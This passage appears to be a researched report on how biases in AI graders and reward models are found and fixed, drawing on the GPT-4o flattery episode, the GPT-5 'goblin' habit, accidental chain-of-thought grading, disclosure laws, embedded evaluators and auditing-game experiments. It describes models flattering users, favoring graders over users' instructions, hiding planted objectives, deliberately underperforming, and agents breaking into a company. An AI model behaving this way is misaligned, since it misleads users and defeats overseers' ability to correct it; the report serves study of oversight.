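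The New York Times account makes the warning sound clearer. The candidate version, called HH inside the company, had won the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. Members of the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought that HH validated users in over-the-top language, and three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate, since a discussion on Slack need not count as an explicit flag in a formal test. But people who read only OpenAI's post would not have known that staff had discussed sycophancy by name.

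OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy. Anthropic developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues released their questions, along with results for two OpenAI models, 18 months before the update.

#### The repair and the promises

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce small updates and their known limitations. None of these promises would let outsiders inspect a reward signal or rerun the company's tests.

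Returning to an earlier version, a March update called GG, did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. The next default model, GPT-5, was less validating and arrived in August, so GG's sycophancy seems to have lasted a little over three months after OpenAI publicly recognised the problem.

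### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI published its other account, *Where the goblins came from*, on 29 April 2026. It concerns a harmless habit, but it traces the habit to one reward signal in much more detail than the GPT-4o posts did.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which staff did not consider alarming.

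The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, early in 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 reported three goblins in four messages and asked what in the training could have caused them. Other users suggested that "goblin" was a compact metaphor for messy systems, or that OpenAI was using the word as a watermark. They were right about the habit but had no way to tell which explanation was correct.

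OpenAI's staff could look at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. All the other responses, 97.5% of the total, produced the remaining 33.3%. The ratio between the two rates is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.34}\approx 78,$$

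so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as a response elsewhere. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that goblin mentions under this personality had risen by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which is roughly a fortyfold increase.

The playful prompt could have explained part of this without any fault in the rewards. So the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during training. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

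That percentage is hard to interpret by itself. Even a signal unaffected by creature mentions would score the creature answers higher in about half of the datasets by chance. OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were (16 out of 21 would give 76.2%) or how much mentioning a goblin raised the score. It also did not explain whether the signal came from a reward model or an LLM judge, or why it gave creature answers higher scores.

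#### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also began mentioning goblins more often without that prompt. OpenAI tracked the rate of goblin mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that a habit learned under one prompt had carried over to others.

Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. If some of the highly rewarded answers contain the word "goblin", the next round of training teaches the model to use it more often. When OpenAI searched the example conversations for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

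OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Mentions of creatures rose again in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to stop the mentions.

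Outsiders found the instruction before OpenAI explained it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes a report that OpenAI had published it the week before, in the open-source code for Codex, and that it appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. Willison (2026) quoted the line on 28 April, and OpenAI's explanation came out the next day. People could see the repair in the published code, but they could not work out the cause of the problem from it.

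The evidence that the reward caused the model's habit of mentioning creatures is fairly strong, since the habit was concentrated in one personality and the reward for that personality favored it. The strongest test would be to retrain the same model without the reward, which OpenAI did not report doing. Outsiders can at least check for the habit in later models by counting how often their outputs mention creatures.

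### Who carried out each step

The table sorts the work in the two OpenAI episodes by the four steps of correction.

| Step | GPT-4o, 2025 | Goblins, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Some staff before launch, then users within a day or so; the company's metrics missed it | Users complained about the tone, a staff member suggested the words, and usage data confirmed the rise |
| Tracing | Staff, who knew what had changed in the training | Staff, using data on each personality and the scores from training |
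| Correcting | Staff, with a new system prompt and a return to an earlier version | Staff, by removing the reward, filtering data and adding an instruction |
| Checking | Staff had to build new tests; journalists reported that the earlier version was also sycophantic | Staff used counts from ChatGPT; users can look for the words in new models |

Outsiders helped at the beginning and the end, but everything in between depended on the company. On AlpacaEval, by contrast, outsiders proposed their own corrections for length and could test them on the stored verdicts.

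### Do companies notice more or less than outsiders?

Developers arguably notice more than outsiders do. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even a rare habit soon appears often in the company's records. No outsider could have calculated the 175% rise in mentions of goblins across all of ChatGPT, or known that one personality accounted for two-thirds of them. Staff also use new models before the public does, which is how they found the goblins in GPT-5.5. Their advantage grows when they look for a cause, because they can compare the scores that different answers received in training.

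However, a company can have the data without examining it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, a month before the update that the company withdrew.

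Commercial measures can also make a bias look like an improvement. Users returned to HH more often, which counted in its favor. Commercial pressure continued after the episode. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company that wants users to return will find it easier to correct a bias that irritates them than one they enjoy.

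Outside researchers don't face this commercial pressure, but they can usually study only the finished model. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to confirm that the thumbs signal caused the flattery, or to test whether giving the signal less weight would have been enough to prevent it.

The companies probably notice conspicuous biases sooner than outsiders could, and trace them far better. They are less likely to do so when nobody complains about a bias. People remember a strange word like "goblin" and can search for it. But if a private reward model slightly preferred answers about love to answers about freedom, as the Gemma-based models in Christian and colleagues' tests did, a user would see only a series of reasonable answers. Staff could find such a slant using their records, but they would first need a reason to look.

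### An outside review of a grader fault

An outside review can show how much of a company's account depends on trust. In 2026, OpenAI found that some of its graders had received input they should not have. These graders were language models that scored records of another model's work. The records included that model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

OpenAI shared an early draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The group's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT means chain of thought) explains that OpenAI had built a system to detect this fault automatically and found it by scanning past training runs. Nobody had noticed it from the behaviour of the finished models, so users could not have helped find it the way they did with the goblins.

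OpenAI concluded that the fault was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders that did not see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. The reviewer mostly accepted OpenAI's analysis but pointed out that this comparison could miss a small effect. For example, the difference in prompts might easily make two graders disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning.

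Whether a small effect matters depends on how much training used the affected graders. OpenAI stated that these graders had scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, but 1.5% of an enormous training run can still be a lot of training. Redwood Research considered the size of the run the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. The company withheld it because it was commercially sensitive. OpenAI's staff also told the reviewer that one way the fault could matter was unlikely, but said they could not share the reasons.

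The review improved the public account. The reviewer had struggled to judge some of the main claims in the draft, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer ultimately estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the fault would otherwise have caused.

That estimate depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. If they assume that the missing facts support the company, the post looks very reasonable. If they ignore all unsupported claims, it looks somewhat weaker. The reviewer considers it "absolutely not convincing" for readers who assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade them. The reviewer had no evidence that OpenAI had done this, and praised the company for disclosing the problem at all.

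Anthropic had disclosed similar faults. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that gave the reward function access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The post estimates that reading 100 random samples of the exact text sent to the graders would probably have revealed the error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 of them include at least one is

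$$1-0.92^{100}\approx 99.98\%.$$

Someone reading the samples would still need to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. The post says its account of what happened inside Anthropic is speculation. Sampling would probably also have missed a separate error in Opus 4.6. That error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 samples would have at most a 1% chance of including an affected one.

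Redwood Research suggests testing larger samples automatically by changing only the reasoning in a record and checking whether the score changes. This resembles swapping the order of two answers to test an LLM judge for position bias. A company can run the test on a private grader without publishing anything, but someone inside has to decide that such checks are worth the effort. The post estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty training tasks before use would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

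### Faults that never become public

These cases can't be used to estimate how often closed evaluators go wrong or how quickly companies find the faults, because a fault becomes public only if someone notices it and someone discloses it. Suppose two companies each have 20 faults. If one finds 18 and publishes two, while the other finds only two and publishes both, outsiders will see two cases from each.

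The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Users had already drawn too much attention to GPT-4o's flattery for OpenAI to ignore it, and the goblins were funny and did little harm. Companies may be slower to publish a serious fault that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic did disclose grader errors that were embarrassing and that users had not noticed, so companies sometimes publish such faults, but this case is little evidence of how often they do.

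Public benchmarks partly share this problem, because nobody can count their undiscovered biases. But when outsiders find one, they usually want to publish it, and the benchmark's owner cannot stop them. The owner of a closed evaluator normally decides whether to disclose a bias, unless employees talk to reporters, as they did at OpenAI.

Comparing delays has a similar problem. OpenAI took about three days to act on the flattery in April 2025 and several months to trace the goblins, while preference leakage on public leaderboards went unmeasured for about two years. An average of such delays includes only biases that people eventually found. It would leave out an unnoticed bias in a private reward model, even one that had been there since 2023.

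## What developers disclose and what laws require

Few companies routinely publish details of their evaluators, though doing so would let outsiders look for faults before anyone complained. The broadest survey of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot.

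### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

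The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

The drop overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, explains that this was the first edition to change the indicators and that it made several of them harder to meet. The four companies scored for the first time also lowered the average, which would have been about 49 without them. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

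None of the 100 indicators mentions reward models, graders or preference data in its name or short definition. The table shows the closest ones.

| Indicator | What it asks for | What an answer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model objectives | The learning objective of each training stage | Which features a grader scores highly |
| New human-generated data sources | The five largest sources | Whether people wrote answers or compared them |
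| Instructions for data generation | The instructions behind that data | The choices people then made |
| Usage data used in training | The five largest sources among the company's own products | How much weight thumbs-up votes carried |
| Model dependencies | The models it derives from, such as a teacher | The models that graded it |

A company could therefore do very well on the index while keeping its judge prompts, reward models and scores private.

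Companies scored poorly even on these related topics. Stanford CRFM reports that most did badly on disclosing how they acquired their data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on the four indicators for model information, one of which covers model dependencies. This missing information makes preference leakage harder to detect.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives a score of zero to OpenAI's answer about how it acquired the data for two of its models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI answered by quoting their system card, the report a company publishes alongside a new model. The quoted passage lists public information, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". A reader cannot tell from it whether the trainers wrote example answers, compared answers for a reward model, or did both.

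### Specifications and graders

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents about how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, respectively. These documents let outsiders distinguish a fault from a deliberate choice. For example, if a chatbot flatters its users although its specification discourages flattery, that is a fault.

The behaviour a company specifies can differ from the behaviour its graders reward in training. Staff turn the specification into instructions for annotators or a prompt for an LLM judge, a reward model may learn something other than the specified behaviour from the annotators' choices, and the company then decides how to weight its reward signals. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the company's mix of rewards apparently favoured it.

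In *Lecture 8* of the course based on his textbook, Lambert describes the link between training data and behaviour as largely unaudited. Outsiders can read the Model Spec, but they usually do not see the instructions given to annotators. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were a well-known exception, but they later disappeared from the web, and Lambert now hosts a copy he recovered.

System cards can supply some of the missing information when they report a fault in a grader, but they are less helpful about graders that seem to work. For instance, Google's model cards for Gemini have listed human preference data among the training material without describing the comparisons behind it. A reader would need at least some answers and their scores to check a grader against a specification.

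### How far the open releases go

The most open developers publish much more, but no release covers every step from annotators' instructions to the trained model. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, he knows of no open model with fully open human preference data and collection methods. In his lecture, he says there are "very few". He gives the same best example in both, the HelpSteer collections behind Nvidia's open Nemotron models, so the two statements probably differ only in how strictly he defines "fully open".

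Cost is one obstacle to collecting human preference data. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out much of the early material. Old data is also less useful for a new model, because comparisons work best when the answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained. Many new teams therefore skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. This saves money, but the new model can inherit the biases of someone else's evaluator.

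The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has published copies of its Olmo 3 model from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. Outsiders can compare the copies to test what the training changed, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy.

They also let an outsider repeat an experiment that began inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. The blogger vigji explains the method in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026). The researchers took copies of a model from different points in training, used invented documents to teach each copy what its grader liked and what another authority liked, then tested which of the two it tried to please.

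In a course project, vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's models, which were trained differently, and it is one person's attempt. But vigji published the code, the documents and every test output, so others can look for mistakes. They can't check the original result this way without copies of OpenAI's models.

Olmo 3 is less useful for studying reward models because its preference training did not use one. Nvidia's data and AI2's checkpoints each make part of the training process public, but for different models.

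### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to document their graders. Under Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". For a model trained against a reward model, full documentation would describe that reward model. But the annex doesn't mention reward models or graders, and a provider might write only that it had trained the model on human preferences.

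The annex also covers where the training data came from and methods for detecting identifiable biases in it. Preference comparisons arguably count as training data, although developers may use them to train only the reward model and not the finished model directly.

The public has no right to read this documentation. Providers must give it on request to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, which have to protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model get a narrower set of information, and everyone else gets a summary of the training content. So an official could learn of a bias in a grader that outside researchers would never hear about.

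The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds a standard form for the documentation. The form's sample answer about training mentions a dataset of human preferences but does not describe a reward model. For the most capable models, companies that sign the code also send the AI Office a report that includes a specification of the model's intended behavior. Like the Model Spec, that specification describes intentions but not rewards. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their index, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies.

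The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. Neither the Act nor the code makes clear whether this access includes a reward model that the company never sells or releases.

The American state laws focus on severe harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus. A catastrophic risk assessment might cover a grader that rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers, but almost certainly not a reward model that favors long answers or prefers "Love" to "Freedom".

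Illinois will also require audits starting in 2028. These could matter more than another published document because auditors can ask for evidence. But the available sources don't make clear whether auditors will examine training graders or only check that a company follows its own safety plan. If they only check the plan, a company that left graders out of it would not have to give auditors any evidence about them.

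### Evaluators inside the companies

A voluntary arrangement may cover more of the training process than any of these laws. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still control much of what evaluators can see and publish.

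Anthropic started first, on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish some safety-relevant information, including training information, because it was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators examine this material and publish their conclusions. Six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

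OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four groups may get model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. Under its agreement, Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

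Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the most specific account of Apollo's access.

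| Evaluator | Subject | Material that bears on graders | Main limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams see them | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | CNA |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether training encourages it | Code, datasets and training runs, with rewards | Agreed models and periods; approved employees | UA.News |
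| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records | Only that run in the first phase | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests and many training transcripts | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models | Transluce |

Apollo's access to rewards is the most promising item for detecting evaluator bias. If the team can see many answers with their scores, it can estimate how many points the grader gives for length or agreement, much as OpenAI's staff compared answers with and without goblins. Tracing a bias to its source would also require material such as the judge prompt or the preference data, which may or may not be among the "relevant code and datasets" that Apollo will receive.

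Apollo will assess the narrower question of whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. A grader that doesn't encourage this could still penalize honest expressions of doubt or favor one set of values. METR's access at Anthropic roughly matches that of the company's risk assessment teams, but published accounts don't establish whether those teams can inspect reward models.

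Evaluators' access to staff matters too, because records alone don't show what employees suspected. Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with approved employees, unless it involves OpenAI first. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators at OpenAI could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees had discussed sycophancy on Slack before the GPT-4o update. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

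The first published reviews cover subjects other than bias in AI evaluators. METR lists two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research, and a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. That test found several new weaknesses, so outside reviewers can find faults in internal systems that the company missed.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of narrowing the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo plans a separate report on training incentives and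 has promised to list the questions it could not assess, which may show whether it could examine the graders.

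## Which kinds of access would keep biases correctable

Researchers can test how much access matters by training a fault into a model, hiding it, and varying the material they give investigators. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check which investigators find it.

### The auditing game

The best-known experiment of this kind is the "auditing game" that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They invented 52 biases and trained a language model on documents that attributed these biases to reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models penalized semicolons in JavaScript and gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The language model learned to act on these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so.

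The investigators received the finished model but no reward model. They were in much the same position as people who notice a chatbot's odd habits and want to know what its training rewarded.

According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams found the hidden objective without being told what it was. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not. One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, since that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

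AI agents can play the game many more times than people can. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents.

Interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity, and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. In one run, an agent suspected from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the model. OpenAI's staff also searched training data when they investigated the goblins. Outsiders can't analyse the internal activity of the leading commercial models or search their training data.

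### Comparing two versions of a model

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recovered some of the planted biases without using either the weights or the training data. Their method compares a model with the version it was trained from. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, the method calculates

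$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x),$$

where $\ell^v_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell^v_{\text{old}}$ are the logits from the two versions. With the recommended settings, it does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. It notes the 100 tokens that rose most at each position and then counts which tokens came up most often across all 30,000 positions.

A model trained on documents about chocolate may slightly favour the word "chocolate" even in a text about football. Nobody would notice this in its answers, but the effect adds up over thousands of positions.

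The researchers tried the method on an open copy of the auditing game built on Llama 3.3 70B. It found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Variants of "AI" took the first four places on the list, which fits the biases' common theme. "Kotlin", a programming language named in one of the biases, came fifth, and "chocolate" came eighth. When the researchers used Spanish or multilingual texts, color words also appeared, matching a planted bias about Spanish answers that mention a color.

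These tokens are only clues. An auditor who saw "chocolate" could not tell from the token alone that the model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The researchers already had the list of biases when they matched tokens to it, but an auditor without the list would have to guess a bias from each token and test the guess.

A company could run this comparison on every new release, or give outsiders the logits so they could run it. The comparison might have put "goblin" on the list for GPT-5.1, although nobody has reported trying it. Flattery would be harder to find this way because it doesn't depend on any single word.

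### When more access did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users who are wrong. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many plain-text openings, without the usual chat format, for the target model to continue. This tool did not look inside the target model. Another tool made the target write the user's next message. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because the users it invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic. None of the interpretability tools did as well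 overall, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

This doesn't contradict the auditing game, because none of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data. The results suggest that a company could help auditors a good deal by letting them send raw text to a model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. But most of the gain came on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that learned it from example conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training to hide it, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

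The value of access also depends on the fault. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of a model they could see. The auditors needed more queries and a larger network to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently on average, and seeing inside the model helped little. They did need to see inside the model to detect a developer who reported its response to a different question. With only the final yes-or-no predictions, they did no better than guessing at this, however many queries they made.

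AUROC, the measure used for lie detection, is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest answer. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90 on average, about the same as one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer (0.92). With full access and all the data, the average reached 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on types of lies the auditor had not trained on. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) reports similar variation for biases planted in medical models. All three interpretability tools helped the auditor find biases about race, but one made biases about age harder to find.

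These experiments are a limited guide to biases in real evaluators. Researchers planted the faults through narrow training, which can leave clearer traces than a preference that builds up over millions of rewards. Few human teams have taken part, and the investigators knew there was something to find. Kocher and colleagues describe a different game in which only two of five models deliberately did badly on some tests, and the auditors classified just one of the five correctly. A company's own staff usually have a harder task, since they don't know how many of their evaluators are faulty.

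### Six proposals

Auditors often classify access by how much of a model they can see, from only its answers ("black-box") to its full weights ("white-box"). That scale doesn't cover the evaluators that trained the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, training details, source code and logs, and describes this access as currently highly limited. The table shows how six proposals for opening up evaluators would support the four steps of correction.

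| Proposal | Noticing | Tracing | Correcting | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published judge prompts and rubrics | Faults in the wording | A little | Outsiders can suggest better wording | Only with the same judge model |
| Scores through a research interface | Any bias that a researcher thinks to test | Which signal favors a feature | Company only | Yes, if the interface covers the repaired evaluator |
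| Retired reward models | Yes, but late | Yes, especially with the training data | On a copy | On a copy |
| Dated logs of changes to rewards | When to look | Narrows the list of suspects | Which change to undo | No |
| Post-mortems with data | In other companies' models | Outsiders can test the company's explanation | Others can copy the repair | In part |
| Confidential access for auditors | Yes | Yes | Advice only | Yes, if the auditors return |

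#### Judge prompts and rubrics

Publishing prompts and rubrics would take very little effort. Anyone could look for faults in the wording or run a prompt on another model, as Wang and colleagues did with the Vicuna team's prompt in 2023. The results would be approximate unless the company also let outsiders use the same judge model.

Published prompts would probably have shown little in the two OpenAI cases. The thumbs signal came from users' clicks, so there was no prompt to publish. The part of the Nerdy personality's system prompt that OpenAI has published told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but doesn't mention creatures. If the grader had similar instructions, reading them would not have led anyone to expect goblins. A list of reward signals and their weights would have been more useful for GPT-4o, whose flattery apparently came from a change in their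 balance.

#### Scores through a research interface

In a 2023 blog post, *Growing Needs for Accessing State-of-the-Art Reward Models*, Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to give researchers API access to its reward models. With such access, a researcher could alter one feature of an answer and see whether the score changed.

This kind of test needs few scores. Suppose a researcher scores $n$ answers with and without a feature, and the differences between the paired scores have a standard deviation of $s$. The uncertainty in the average difference, its standard error, is

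$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $s$ is 1 point, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.1 points, so a bias of 0.5 points would be easy to detect. Detecting a bias of 0.05 points as easily would take about 10,000 pairs.

Before the GPT-4o update, a researcher could have sent flattering and plain versions of the same answers to each reward signal and measured how much higher the thumbs signal scored the flattering versions. To predict the effect on ChatGPT, the researcher would also have needed the combined score, because a signal that rewards flattery might do no harm if its weight is small. The same test would have detected the bias toward goblins, but only if the researcher already suspected the word and could query the Nerdy reward separately.

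The interface would require some engineering work and computing power from a company, and it would make the reward model easier to copy. Researchers could also miss biases that appear only in the scores of answers unlike those they submit. A policy in training may learn to write such answers, and two reward models that agree on every submitted text can still disagree about them.

#### Retired reward models

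A company could release a reward model after it stops using it. The essay *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, argues for releasing current ones too. It says that more people could then look for weaknesses while the stakes are still fairly low, and that the public should be able to see which values guide AI systems. It also argues that companies could still compete, because few can afford to train the largest language models.

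Outsiders could do much more with a released reward model than with an interface. They could repeat the tests that Fein and colleagues ran on open models, examine the model's internal activity and try repairs on a copy. OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward in 2026, so it would be a natural candidate for release. Researchers could measure how many points it gave for mentioning a goblin and whether it also rewarded other odd words. Releasing the thumbs signal could show how strongly it rewarded flattery.

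The main drawback is delay. If OpenAI released the Nerdy reward a year after removing it, outsiders would receive it long after GPT-5.5 had learned the habit. But the release could still help, because a newer reward model may have learned from the same comparisons. If outsiders found a bias in the retired model, they would know what to test for in its successors.

#### Dated logs of changes

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues suggested "Reward Reports", documentation that developers keep updating as they refine a system's training and goals. A simpler version would publicly list the dates when a company added, removed or reweighted a reward signal. Chatbot Arena already publishes a similar log for its ranking methods.

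Such a log would have been useful in April 2025. When users began complaining about flattery, an entry reading "added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward" would have given them an obvious cause to investigate. Instead, they learned about the signal on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had not said enough about the changes. In the goblin case, a log could have shown whether the Nerdy reward was introduced at about the time the creatures began appearing in responses.

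A log of changes can be misleading if several happen together, as they did in the GPT-4o update. Readers would have seen several possible causes and had no way to choose between them without scores. Logs take little effort to keep, although competitors could learn from them which kinds of training a company finds useful.

#### Post-mortems with data

OpenAI's explanations of the flattery and the goblins were useful, but readers could check little of either. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* says OpenAI released enough information for readers to judge its decision to launch, but less about how the flattery arose. It also points out that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

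In *How an RL Glitch Accidentally Transforms into Internet Culture*, the blogger Bogdanovici lists what the explanation of the goblins left out, including the absolute rates, the confidence intervals, and how much the prompt, the reward and the reused training data each contributed to the effect.

A single extra number can matter a lot, such as the number of datasets behind OpenAI's finding that the Nerdy reward favored creature words in 76.2% of them. If there were 21, and the reward was really indifferent to creatures, chance alone would produce at least 16 favorable ones with probability

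$$\frac{1}{2^{21}}\sum_{k=16}^{21}\binom{21}{k}\approx 1.3\%.$$

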